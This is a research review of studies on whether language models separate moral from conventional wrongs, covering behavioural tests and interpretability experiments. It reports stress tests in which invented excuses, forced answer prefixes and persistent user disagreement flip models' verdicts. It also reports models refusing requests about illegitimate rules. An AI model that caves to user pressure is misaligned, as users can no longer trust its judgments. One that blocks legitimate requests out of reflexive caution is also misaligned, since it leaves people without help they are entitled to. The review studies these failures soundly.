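Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, used ten misdeeds from Aharoni's earlier research with offenders. In the five moral ones, the culprit robs a man at gunpoint, hits a boy delivering pizza, shoots a dog, sets a fire or misuses a credit card. The five conventional ones include wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and, for a man, wearing a skirt to the office. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. They kept the best student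 answer for each act.

A sample of 286 American adults then compared the two answers on ten qualities, without being told that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, fairer, more trustworthy and more virtuous, though not more compassionate. The preference was statistically significant but moderate. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 10 (choosing GPT-4 every time), the median for overall quality was 1.4. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on the moral acts (a median of 0.9 out of 5) than on the conventional ones (0.4). When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified the chatbot's answers more than half the time.

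This finding concerns how good GPT-4's explanations sound. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 whether the T-shirt would be fine if the family had invited mourners to dress casually, or whether the robbery would be fine in a town that allowed it. The way they chose the student answers also blurs the distinction, because they preferred answers that gave at least one moral reason, for the funeral and the restaurant as well as the robbery. A student who wrote only that eating with one's fingers breaks a custom understood the case well but may have lost marks.

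Aharoni and colleagues write that GPT-4 could draw the typical distinctions between moral and conventional misdeeds, "but so can criminal psychopaths". The claim about psychopaths rests on Aharoni's 2012 sorting experiment with offenders. The claim about GPT-4 goes beyond the 2024 experiment, which scored people's preferences between explanations but not GPT-4's classification of the acts.

### How wrong is an old telephone?

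Ratings of wrongness come a little closer to Turiel's questions. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six developers 116 one-sentence scenarios that other researchers had already tested on a representative sample of Americans. Each model rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In most scenarios, someone breaks a moral norm. For example, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, or a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. For comparison, some scenarios describe someone who departs only from a social norm, such as a person who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one.

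Models from four of the developers gave the social-norm scenarios an average of about 0. Meta's models and xAI's Grok models rated them at least as severely as the American participants did. Overall, the models ranked the kinds of scenario in roughly the same order as people did. They were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. In Haidt's study, they would have resembled the Philadelphia students more than the students' poorer neighbours.

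Most of these models avoid the crudest failure, which is to condemn everything unusual. The result is weaker evidence about conventions in Turiel's sense, because keeping an old telephone breaks no rule. A pupil who wears pajamas where the school forbids them does something wrong for as long as the rule lasts, and an interviewer needs the subject to condemn this first to see whether permission changes the judgment. Kirgis also measured only seriousness, which isn't one of Turiel's criteria. The models could add a comment explaining each rating, but they gave the number first, so the comment may be a justification composed afterwards.

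Ratings can also depend on who is asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) varied the user's role in the prompt, using roles such as judge and debt collector. Ratings for killing, disabling someone and causing pain stayed near the top of the scale for nearly every role, while ratings for breaking the law moved much more. One would expect this from a system that treats injuries as wrong in themselves and lawbreaking as wrong only under certain conditions. But ratings near the maximum have little room to rise, so some of the stability may come from the scale. GPT-4.1-mini also did not fit the pattern. It rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing, especially when the user was a judge, a repossession agent, a casino pit boss or someone else whose job involves enforcing rules.

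### Backgrounds that excuse the act

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, came closest to asking about permission. They tested 23 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on Moralise, a benchmark based on Turiel's theory. Each item pairs a picture with a short description, and the model gives a single letter to indicate whether the behaviour is morally acceptable. The researchers then put pressure on the models and counted how often their verdicts reversed.

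One kind of pressure resembles Turiel's questions. The researchers had a second language model invent a cultural, historical or legal background that seemed to excuse the act, and added it to the prompt. In another kind, a simulated user kept contradicting the model for up to five turns, for instance by insisting that the behaviour was common practice. The researchers also forced some answers to begin with words that contradicted the model's own verdict, wrote the invented background inside the picture, or marked the picture with a tick or a cross. The table gives average flip rates for the benchmark's three domains.

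| Pressure | Personal | Interpersonal | Societal | Largest gap between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented background in the prompt | 40.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% | 3.9 points |
| Answer forced to start with the opposite verdict | 63.0% | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.4 points |
| User keeps disagreeing | 59.7% | 57.6% | 60.0% | 2.4 points |
| Invented background written in the picture | 22.8% | 24.7% | 26.5% | 3.7 points |
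| Tick or cross on the picture | 11.6% | 12.9% | 13.0% | 1.4 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that judgments about society are the least stable because they depend on abstract norms, while judgments about concrete harm change less. Societal verdicts did change most often in every row, but the differences between domains are much smaller than Turiel's theory predicts. Children typically change their verdict on the pajamas but not on the push, whereas an invented background overturned about two in five of the models' verdicts in every domain.

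Similar averages across the domains don't show whether the models draw the distinction, because the domains don't match it closely enough. The societal domain includes justice, which Turiel counts as moral, and respect for authority, which he mostly doesn't. If each domain mixes moral and conventional acts, similar averages could hide a large difference between the two kinds.

The scoring is also a problem because it counts every flipped verdict as a failure. That makes sense for one of the researchers' own examples, in which the added text calls a refugee a criminal to excuse taking his children away and leaving them without proper care, but it wouldn't for a pupil who calls her teacher by her first name at a school that turns out to allow it. That background should change the verdict, and a model that kept its original verdict would be making the same mistake as Blair's prisoners. Verdicts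 can also flip from acceptance to condemnation, so the flip rates don't show how often the added background removed condemnation.

One small LLaVA model reversed about 97% of its verdicts when a user persistently disagreed, while the largest InternVL3 model reversed about 14%. A model choosing at random between the two possible answers would reverse its verdict about half the time, so the 97% rate means that the user's disagreement was steering the answer. Larger models were steadier in the InternVL3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model reversed its verdicts more often than the smallest. All 23 models were open and small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the rates may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

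Two other studies test the reverse of permission, where a rule exists but no longer has to be obeyed. *Blind Refusal* (2026) collected 1,290 requests for help getting around rules made by 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. In some cases the body that made the rule had seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction, and in others the rule was unjust or absurd. The paper reports that models refuse such requests. A model that saw these rules as binding only because a legitimate authority had made them should object less when the authority has no standing. But a model that refuses to help may not judge the act wrong. It might refuse because it was trained to be cautious about anything that sounds illicit, and agree, if asked, that the rule has no force.

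*Principled Under Pressure* includes a second set of scenarios in which following the rule harms somebody. The paper reports that in these scenarios, what it calls the "brake" on models' conduct favored following the rule over protecting the potential victim. If that holds generally, the restraint that developers have trained into these models is closer to Ana's than to Ben's. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of scenarios also differ in length and in who wrote them.

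### Answers already in the textbook

A model could answer Turiel's original interview perfectly without understanding the answers, by reproducing what it has read. The interview's cases, such as the push off the swing and the pajamas, appear in decades of psychology papers, textbooks and encyclopedia articles, usually with the typical answers and an explanation of what they mean.

For *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave Google's model LaMDA text versions of twelve classic experiments from developmental psychology. In pilot runs, LaMDA cited the published papers in its answers. The researchers therefore changed the names, objects and colours, and replaced the word "blicket", which earlier psychologists had invented so that no child would know it. On a scale from 0 to 5, LaMDA then averaged 4.33 on the social and moral tasks and 1.34 on reasoning about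 causes.

The moral/conventional task wasn't among the twelve, and the high score may be partly due to the conversion into text. In one of the original experiments, infants watched puppets and had to infer from their movements that one was helping and another was getting in the way. LaMDA read a description of the scene and scored a perfect 5.0. It did worse when someone dropped an object. Children notice whether the person dropped it on purpose, but LaMDA sometimes offered to help even then.

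Changing the names would be a less useful control in Turiel's interview than in a puzzle about who knows where a marble is. A story in which Ravi pushes Mei off a climbing frame still involves pushing, which is on Cleo's list. To test for more than knowledge of the list, the researcher has to invent a new kind of harm.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn lists of this sort without learning what the entries have in common. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) trained models to label situations by the moral concern they raise. Accuracy became much higher on the training cases than on new ones, and on one dataset accuracy on new cases didn't improve at all. The same procedure generalized better on a standard task of classifying the sentiment of sentences. These results show why high accuracy on familiar cases proves little, but they are weak evidence about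 condemnation because the labels identify a concern, such as care or loyalty, and not whether an act is wrong.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six models on familiar and new material. Their first experiment used twelve moral scenarios from published datasets. Models and members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would need to know. The researchers kept the best human response to each scenario, and 590 people compared responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best on picking out the relevant features, where judges would choose its response over the human one about 58% of the time (a log-odds advantage of 0.33).

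The second experiment used twelve unpublished scenarios. The researchers removed morally loaded words and left in plenty of irrelevant detail, so that respondents had to notice what mattered. Several of the models then did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. This reversal fits the suspicion that published scenarios make the task much easier for models, either because the models have seen them before or because the irrelevant detail has already been removed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since the new scenarios differed from the old ones in both respects.

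Almost every evaluation in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues presents cases trimmed in this way, and 66 of the 69 use fixed sets of cases that later models may well have seen in training. Turiel's stories are trimmed as much as any. For example, "A boy pushes another boy off a swing, and he cries" describes little besides the wrong and the victim.

### Speaking at stage six

A model's reasons might seem better evidence of moral understanding than its verdicts, since reasons distinguish a judgment about touching a hot stove from one about harming a victim. Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including one about a man who considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. Another language model sorted the responses into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The distribution across stages was the reverse of the one found in studies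 of people.

| Kohlberg's stages | Models' responses | Typical share among people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: fear of punishment, self-interest, others' approval | 4% | about 30% |
| 4: keeping to society's rules | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6: rights and universal principles | 86% | about 20% |

Every model, even the smallest, averaged at least stage 5. Kasat and colleagues propose that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without developing the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Some models, with GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout among the clearest cases, argued in the language of stages 5 and 6 but chose the action that goes with stage 3 or 4. When a justification doesn't match the choice, it is unlikely to have produced it.

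Other parts of the argument are less convincing. The models' stages barely varied from one dilemma to the next, which the researchers take to mean that the models weren't responding to the dilemmas at all. But a stage is a very coarse summary. A human philosopher who appealed to patients' rights in one case and to the duty to keep promises in another would also score 5 or 6 on both. The researchers acknowledge that the argument is also partly circular, because Kohlberg's top stages describe much the same qualities that developers train models to display. They offer a model tuned for programming as a partial control, since it had less training on moral language and, they say, scored lower. But it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size from the same family.

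Other evidence also points toward the ventriloquism hypothesis. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, models' scores on a test of Kohlberg's stages drop substantially when researchers change the language or the wording of the prompt. The review also describes models that adjust their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt mentions, so those justifications can't all be the basis for a model's verdict.

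Turiel's permission question is useful for testing language models for the same reason that it suits four-year-olds. The answer is yes or no, so eloquence does not affect the score. A model can write about human dignity at Kohlberg's stage 6 and still answer that the robbery would be fine if the mayor had allowed it.

### Knowing better than they act

Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral concepts from acting on them, and hold that today's models are much further ahead in understanding than in behaviour. They think training could draw on this unused understanding to improve behaviour. On this view, a model's moral failures need not show that it lacks a moral concept. A model that drops its objection to theft after five rounds of contradiction may understand well what is wrong with theft, but give way because it has also learned to agree with users.

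Liu and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that similar failures come from a defect in the models' "internal understanding of moral concepts", because three remedies each restored so few of the overturned verdicts. Telling the model to follow its safety policy restored 22%, asking it to review its own answer restored 38%, and having it restate the case without the misleading material restored 31%.

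The rescued verdicts seem to favour Snoswell's side, since a model that returns to its first answer when asked to check it presumably hadn't lost whatever produced that answer. The other verdicts fit both readings. Experiments on a model's internal components could help decide between the readings, as could a comparison across tasks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' questionnaire scores with the advice they give people in moral dilemmas, and a researcher could do the same for questions about permission. For example, a model might answer that cheating a tenant is wrong even where the law allows it, but then help a landlord there do it.

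On another view, the question of what models have learned is badly posed. If moral rules are one kind of social norm, as Heath argues, then every moral learner has to find out which acts the people around them condemn, and a model trained on approved judgments has been given the right kind of evidence. A defender of this view can grant that people treat rules against hurting others as unusually firm. She will explain the firmness by how widely and strongly people hold those rules, and will expect a model to absorb it along with the rules. Her view and Turiel's predict the same answers about theft, which is both harmful and strongly disapproved of, but different answers about a harm that no community has yet had occasion to condemn.

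### Heated cuffs and blue cups

A test with invented misdeeds would reveal such differences. A researcher could write 40 stories about new ways of hurting people and 40 about breaking new rules, all set on a survey ship. In one story about harm, crew members wear heated cuffs that make the wearer's arm ache for an hour when tapped three times. Dorrit, who is bored, taps a sleeping shipmate's cuff three times. In one story about rules, the ship's rules forbid carrying a blue cup past the second door, and Dorrit, who is bored, carries one past it.

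Each story comes in two versions. In one, the captain has forbidden the act, and in the other the captain has announced that anyone may do it. The model answers whether what Dorrit did was wrong, with each version in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

The following numbers are invented, purely to show how the scoring works. The model condemns 38 of the 40 harms when the captain forbids them (95%) and 34 when the captain permits them (85%), a fall of 10 points. It condemns 36 of the 40 breaches of rules while the rules are in force (90%) and 6 once the captain has lifted them (15%), a fall of 75 points. The score is the second fall minus the first:

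(90 − 15) − (95 − 85) = 75 − 10 = 65 points

The first row of the table repeats this result, and the others show three imaginary models that answer differently.

| Imaginary model (all figures invented) | Harms: forbidden → permitted | Fall | Rules: in force → lifted | Fall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tracks the victim | 95% → 85% | 10 | 90% → 15% | 75 | 65 |
| Condemns everything | 100% → 100% | 0 | 100% → 100% | 0 | 0 |
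| Follows every permission | 100% → 0% | 100 | 100% → 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Hardly minds a broken rule | 95% → 85% | 10 | 10% → 5% | 5 | −5 |

As with Blair's eight acts, condemning everything and following every permission both score zero, and only the separate columns tell the two apart.

The last row shows a weakness in the score. That model treats the harms exactly as the first one does, but it objected little to the blue cup even when the cup was forbidden, so permission could not reduce its objection much. This could easily happen in practice, because most of the models Kirgis tested rated departures from social norms close to zero. The researcher can prevent it by testing the stories beforehand and keeping only harms and breaches that the model condemns about equally when both are forbidden. Matching them for seriousness as well would answer Shoemaker's worry that people separate the usual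 items because one kind is worse. The researcher could do this without telling the model that half the stories belong to each kind, as offenders were told in the forced-choice test.

Forty stories of each kind are enough to distinguish these models. If each story counts as an independent trial and every change is from "wrong" to "not wrong", the score of 65 has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 81. With ten stories of each kind, the interval would be twice as wide.

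Even with this design, a model could condemn Dorrit for making somebody's arm ache only because stories that mention pain usually end in condemnation. So each harm story needs a third version in which the cuff has a flat battery, Dorrit knows it, and her taps do nothing. A model that attends to the victim should stop condemning her there, but one that reacts to the mention of aching arms may not. The researcher should also write some stories in the style of Kilov's second experiment, with the effect of the taps in the middle of a dull paragraph about the ship's equipment. The stories should avoid punishment, training exercises and anything the victim has agreed to, since many people accept a whipping or a brutal interrogation drill when the right authority approves it. A group of adults should answer the same stories, because a model shouldn't be held to a perfect score if people don't reach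 one.

A model could score well on all of this and still face Levy's objection about psychopaths, that a respondent may be predicting what most people would say. But nobody has judged the case of the heated cuffs before, so to predict people's verdicts on it, a model has to work out that the sleeper gets hurt and that this is what people would mind. It is then using the reason behind their judgment, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to minding. The objection then applies only to whether the model acts in line with its verdicts, which is tested by comparing them with its advice and actions.

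The same stories could test the view that moral rules are social norms that people hold especially firmly. The researcher would add that the ship's crew despises anyone who carries a blue cup past the second door, and that nobody aboard has ever thought about the cuffs. If the firmness of a model's verdict comes from social disapproval, the captain's permission should now excuse the cup less than the cuff, and the score should turn negative. If it comes from the harm to the victim, the model should accept the captain's permission for the cup but still condemn Dorrit for making the sleeper's arm ache.

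## Do language models process moral and conventional judgments differently inside?

The best-controlled study so far found that language models use largely the same parts to judge moral violations, such as theft, and conventional ones, such as bad table manners. Turiel thought morality was a separate domain of thought, so one might have expected a model that has learned his distinction to use different parts for each. A model's answers may not reveal how it reached them, since two models can give the same verdicts but arrive at them differently. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has these can record what happens inside a model while it reads a sentence, or interfere with it.

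### Copying one part of a run into another

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Each of the model's layers (some small models have sixteen) revises the hidden states. Attention heads make some of these revisions by bringing information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a sentence about mocking a child, a head might carry information about "mocking" to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Neurons make the other revisions, using only the hidden state of the token they are revising.

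In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter for a moral answer. They compared minimal pairs, phrases that differ in only a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They added "is" or "is morally" to each phrase and recorded which words the model predicted next. They scored each prediction by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "good" and "acceptable", and subtracting the probabilities of 14 condemning ones.

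Their main technique is called activation patching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores +0.30 after the comforting phrase and −0.40 after the mocking one. The researchers run the mocking phrase again, but replace the output of one head with what the same head produced for the comforting phrase. If the score rises from −0.40 to −0.33, that head has an effect of 0.07 on this pair. They do this for every head, one at a time, and turn each effect into a share:

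share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all the heads' effects

If the effects of all the heads add up to 1.4, this head's share is 0.07 ÷ 1.4, or 5%.

The researchers used shares because raw effects had misleadingly suggested that most of a model was specialized for morality. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model they tested, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, such as a pair about the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. But the average effect on moral pairs was only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence that used the same sentence frame and answer words. So the difference came from something other than moral content that set the neutral pairs apart, such as their wording.

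### The same heads for cruelty and for bad manners

A head that changes the answer about the crying child could be responding to the cruelty, to any judgment of good or bad behaviour, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs to distinguish these possibilities, and recorded their hypotheses before running any model on the pairs.

Five people rated 242 of the pairs without knowing what each was meant to test. They said which version was better and how much the difference had to do with effects on other people (the moral standard), the doer's own interests, etiquette or convention, taste, or the quality of the evidence. The researchers kept 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 involving one of the other standards, and 40 that only describe something good or bad. On a scale from 0 to 3, the raters gave the moral pairs an average of 2.8 on the moral standard and the etiquette pairs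 0.3.

The study covered 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were the same models after further training to follow instructions. In each model, the researchers had already identified the ten heads that stood out most on an earlier set of moral pairs. If these heads specialize in morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on the new moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence.

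The table shows their share on moral pairs divided by their share on other pairs, averaged over the models. A value of 1 means no difference. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals (97.5% in the top row).

| Moral pairs compared with | Example | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four other standards | | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 0.95 (0.86–1.05) | 0.94 (0.86–1.04) |
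| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 1.05 (0.94–1.18) | 0.94 (0.85–1.06) |
| Taste | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 1.09 (0.99–1.20) | 0.91 (0.84–0.99) |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | 0.91 (0.83–0.99) |
| Descriptions of things | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 1.19 (1.11–1.26) | 1.09 (1.02–1.16) |

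The attention heads contributed about as much when a model judged a conventional violation, such as avoiding the host, as when it judged a moral one, such as mocking a child. If anything, they contributed slightly less for the moral pairs without the word "morally". Turiel's interviewer never uses that word with children, so the column without it is closer to his procedure.

The etiquette result matters most for the moral–conventional distinction, but it rests on only 18 pairs, the ones raters clearly saw as being about etiquette. Liga and colleagues also replaced "morally" with "socially", which suits questions of manners. The heads still carried about the same share for moral pairs as for etiquette pairs (ratio 1.03, interval 0.94 to 1.14). I think this is good evidence that the ten heads don't separate morals from manners. It is weaker evidence about school rules, which somebody in charge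 could cancel. A guest who avoids the host is rude but hasn't broken a rule of that kind.

Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but not that the model depends on that head. To test for dependence, the researchers also replaced the output of the ten heads with its average over all the prompts, which removes whatever the heads contribute to a particular judgment. With "morally" in the prompt, the typical model then lost 23% of its preference for the better version of a moral pair, and 28% for pairs that involve other standards. Without the word, it lost 18% and 21%. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1%.

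In case they had chosen the wrong heads, the researchers chose ten more using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. They did the same with pairs about other standards. When the prompt included "morally", neither set of heads had an advantage of more than a few per cent on its own kind of pair. Without the word, only the heads chosen using the other standards kept an advantage (1.12, against 0.99 for those chosen using moral pairs).

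The heads don't specialize in norms either. They carried about a fifth more of the effect for pairs that involve the other standards than for descriptions of things, but only the first group includes people. When the researchers wrote descriptions of a person's good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a village raffle, the gap disappeared in prompts without "morally" and shrank by half in prompts with it. Winning or losing a raffle is neither right nor wrong, so the heads seem to belong to a general system for judging whether something is good or bad, which the models also use to judge conduct.

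### Telling manners from morals

The same models can tell the standards apart. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then each phrase followed by "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "manners" and "safety". In every model, the most probable word matched the raters' standard for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. The typical confusions were between etiquette and taste, evidence and morality, and morality and prudence, but not between etiquette and morality.

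A model could encode this information without using it to reach a verdict. To test this, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from an intermediate layer which words a model is likely to produce, on the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. With it they found a direction in the hidden state associated with the words for morality. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. For pairs about other standards, the preference fell by about half as much or not at all. So the category influences the moral verdict, but much less than the shared heads do.

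The most useful pairs for the interview are what the researchers call twins, such as a driver who doesn't fasten a child's seatbelt and a driver who doesn't fasten his own. The two cases differ only in who is put in danger. As with Levy's hot stove, the criterion questions can't distinguish the foolish act from the wrong one.

The models' hidden states distinguish the two kinds of judgment. A simple classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin, in which someone else was at risk, 90% of the time. The models also favoured the better version more strongly when someone else was at risk in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and they didn't favour it less strongly in any of the 28. But removing neurons that had seemed specific to morality weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally, so those neurons were apparently responding to the kind of danger and not to who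 was in it. The researchers couldn't find the component that turns information about the victim into a harsher verdict.

Much of what looks moral inside a model is a response to the word "morally". The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. The features that had distinguished moral from neutral prompts were almost as active for a harvest after steady rain, provided that the phrase ended in "is morally". They were nearly inactive for cruelty when the word was missing. When prompts ended in "socially", the etiquette pairs stood apart from the other non-moral pairs in 5 of the 14 autoencoders. This happened in none of them when the prompts ended in "morally" or had no such word. A researcher who finds "moral features" with prompts that contain moral words may therefore have found features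 that mostly detect those words.

### What other studies compared morality with

Other researchers have looked for moral content in hidden states, without asking which attention heads produce the verdict. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used scenarios for five concerns from moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and, because of Turiel's distinction, added breaches of social norms in the same format. To find a direction along which each concern differs from the rest, they subtracted the average hidden state of the comparison scenarios from that of the concern's own scenarios.

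They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The directions separated the posts for all five concerns in all seven base models, so the models had acquired these directions before being trained to give approved answers. Instruction training strengthened some directions and weakened others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts fell on the wrong side of the social-norm baseline in a third of the layers before instruction training and in 4% after it.

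The separation wasn't always large. The researchers report only that it exceeded 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they took each figure from the layer with the greatest separation, which biases the results upward. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Pushing the hidden state along a direction changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in the predicted way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

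Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality consists of several distinct concerns, and against Gray and colleagues' view that people see harm in everything they condemn. I don't think the directions can settle this, because stories about betraying a team and stories about hurting a patient also differ in subject, and a model would presumably separate them for that reason alone. The same problem affects the finding by Liga's team that moral pairs about care differed from other moral pairs in anywhere from 13 to 1,900 neurons. Gray could also accept that the subjects differ and still say that people condemn the harm in each.

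Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined what the moral concerns have in common. For each of six concerns (the same five plus liberty), a simple classifier was trained to tell 32 moral sentences from matched neutral ones in three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each classifier yields a direction, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts handled the same way. So the moral concerns are mostly distinct but share a component that the non-moral concepts lack.

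Reblitz-Richardson calls this component specific to morality relative to the non-moral concepts, which seems at odds with Liga's finding of machinery shared by every kind of judgment. The difference in controls could explain the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted moral sentences with neutral ones and had no classifier for bad manners or foolish risks. The component may therefore reflect that somebody has behaved badly by some standard. It may also reflect emotional charge in general, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges and hasn't ruled out. In Liga's study, an apparent moral excess disappeared when the team replaced neutral pairs with pairs about other standards. Adding etiquette to the concepts tested would show whether the same happens here.

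Yu's results need no such explanation, because Yu and Liga both compared moral cases with conventional ones and found that the hidden state separates them. Liga also found that this information contributes little when a model judges an act good or bad. All three studies are consistent with a model that registers whether a case is moral or conventional, then judges it with parts that it also uses for manners. Liga and colleagues consider their results compatible with the other two. However, only Liga's study measured the parts that produce verdicts, so the three studies agree less closely than this suggests.

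### One system for judging

People may also use shared mechanisms for both kinds of judgment. Yu and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which different moral concerns activated overlapping regions, although finer patterns within those regions still distinguished them. Turiel's claim was about how children judge and reason, and it doesn't require a separate mechanism for moral judgment. Ben condemns chewing gum and pushing for different reasons, but he may well use the same capacity to condemn both. If moral rules are one kind of social norm, as Heath argues, we should expect moral and conventional judgments to share mechanisms. So the shared heads don't show that models fail to grasp the distinction.

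The experiments also don't test the permission question, on which Ana and Ben disagree. Liga's prompts ask whether mocking a child or avoiding the host is good or bad under the usual standards. This corresponds to the interview's opening question, which both children answer alike, so a model that judged like Ana and one that judged like Ben could both rely on the same heads to the same degree. Information about the category might have only a small effect on these answers but a large one when permission is part of the story.

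*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) came closer to testing what a judgment is based on. Shi asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge the same scenarios twice, once by a stated social rule and once by the effects on the people involved. The models' hidden states contained one direction for which of these two questions was asked and another, almost unrelated, for whether the act was acceptable. Pushing a model's hidden states along the first direction also shifted its verdicts.

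But this direction may largely reflect phrasing. On 32 newly written questions, a classifier that read the hidden state correctly identified the way of asking in 19 (59%), when guessing would get about 16. A simple keyword search got 24. Shi's questions also never remove the rule, so they can't show whether a verdict would stay the same without it.

None of these studies varied permission, so authority independence remains untested inside language models. The survey ship stories, in which a captain either forbids or permits an act, would provide suitable pairs. A researcher could copy the hidden states at the captain's announcement from the run where he permits the act into the run where he forbids it. In a model that judges like Ben, this should weaken the verdict on carrying the blue cup but barely change the verdict on tapping the cuff.

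The same method could help with Cleo, who has memorized which acts are wrong no matter what. The researcher would copy the part of the run that concerns the flat battery. If the model then stops condemning the taps, its verdict depended on the sleeper's aching arm and not on tapping as such. The answers alone could show that the verdict changes with the battery, but patching could also show where in the model information about the arm enters the judgment, and whether it follows a separate path from information about the captain.

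Researchers running such an experiment would have to identify the relevant heads again. Liga's ten heads were important when the models continued a sentence with words such as "good" or "wrong", but less reliably important when the models chose between two versions of an act labelled A and B. In that second test, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of twenty random sets in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in 7 of the 14 for the other pairs. Turiel's permission question requires a yes or no answer, and nobody has checked whether the same heads matter for that. Liga's team also gave the instruction-trained models plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, so the results may not describe how these models answer a user.

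The size of the models is another reason for caution. Liga's largest model, from 2024, has 14 billion parameters, and the whole study ran on a single Apple computer. To label some of the extra pairs, including the twins, the researchers used much more capable systems (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which outsiders can't examine internally in this way. Yu's models go up to 70 billion parameters, but Yu didn't look for the heads responsible for a verdict.

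Liga's figures contain a faint sign that model size could matter. When the prompt was only the phrase and "is morally", without the two introductory sentences used in the main tests, the ten heads leaned slightly towards moral pairs, with an average ratio of 1.12. Four of the five highest ratios, between 1.21 and 1.27, came from the four largest models. In all four, the lean vanished when the prompt included the introductory sentences but not the word "morally", so it may be a response to the word. Fourteen models from three families are too few to tell whether a much larger system would develop separate machinery for moral judgments.
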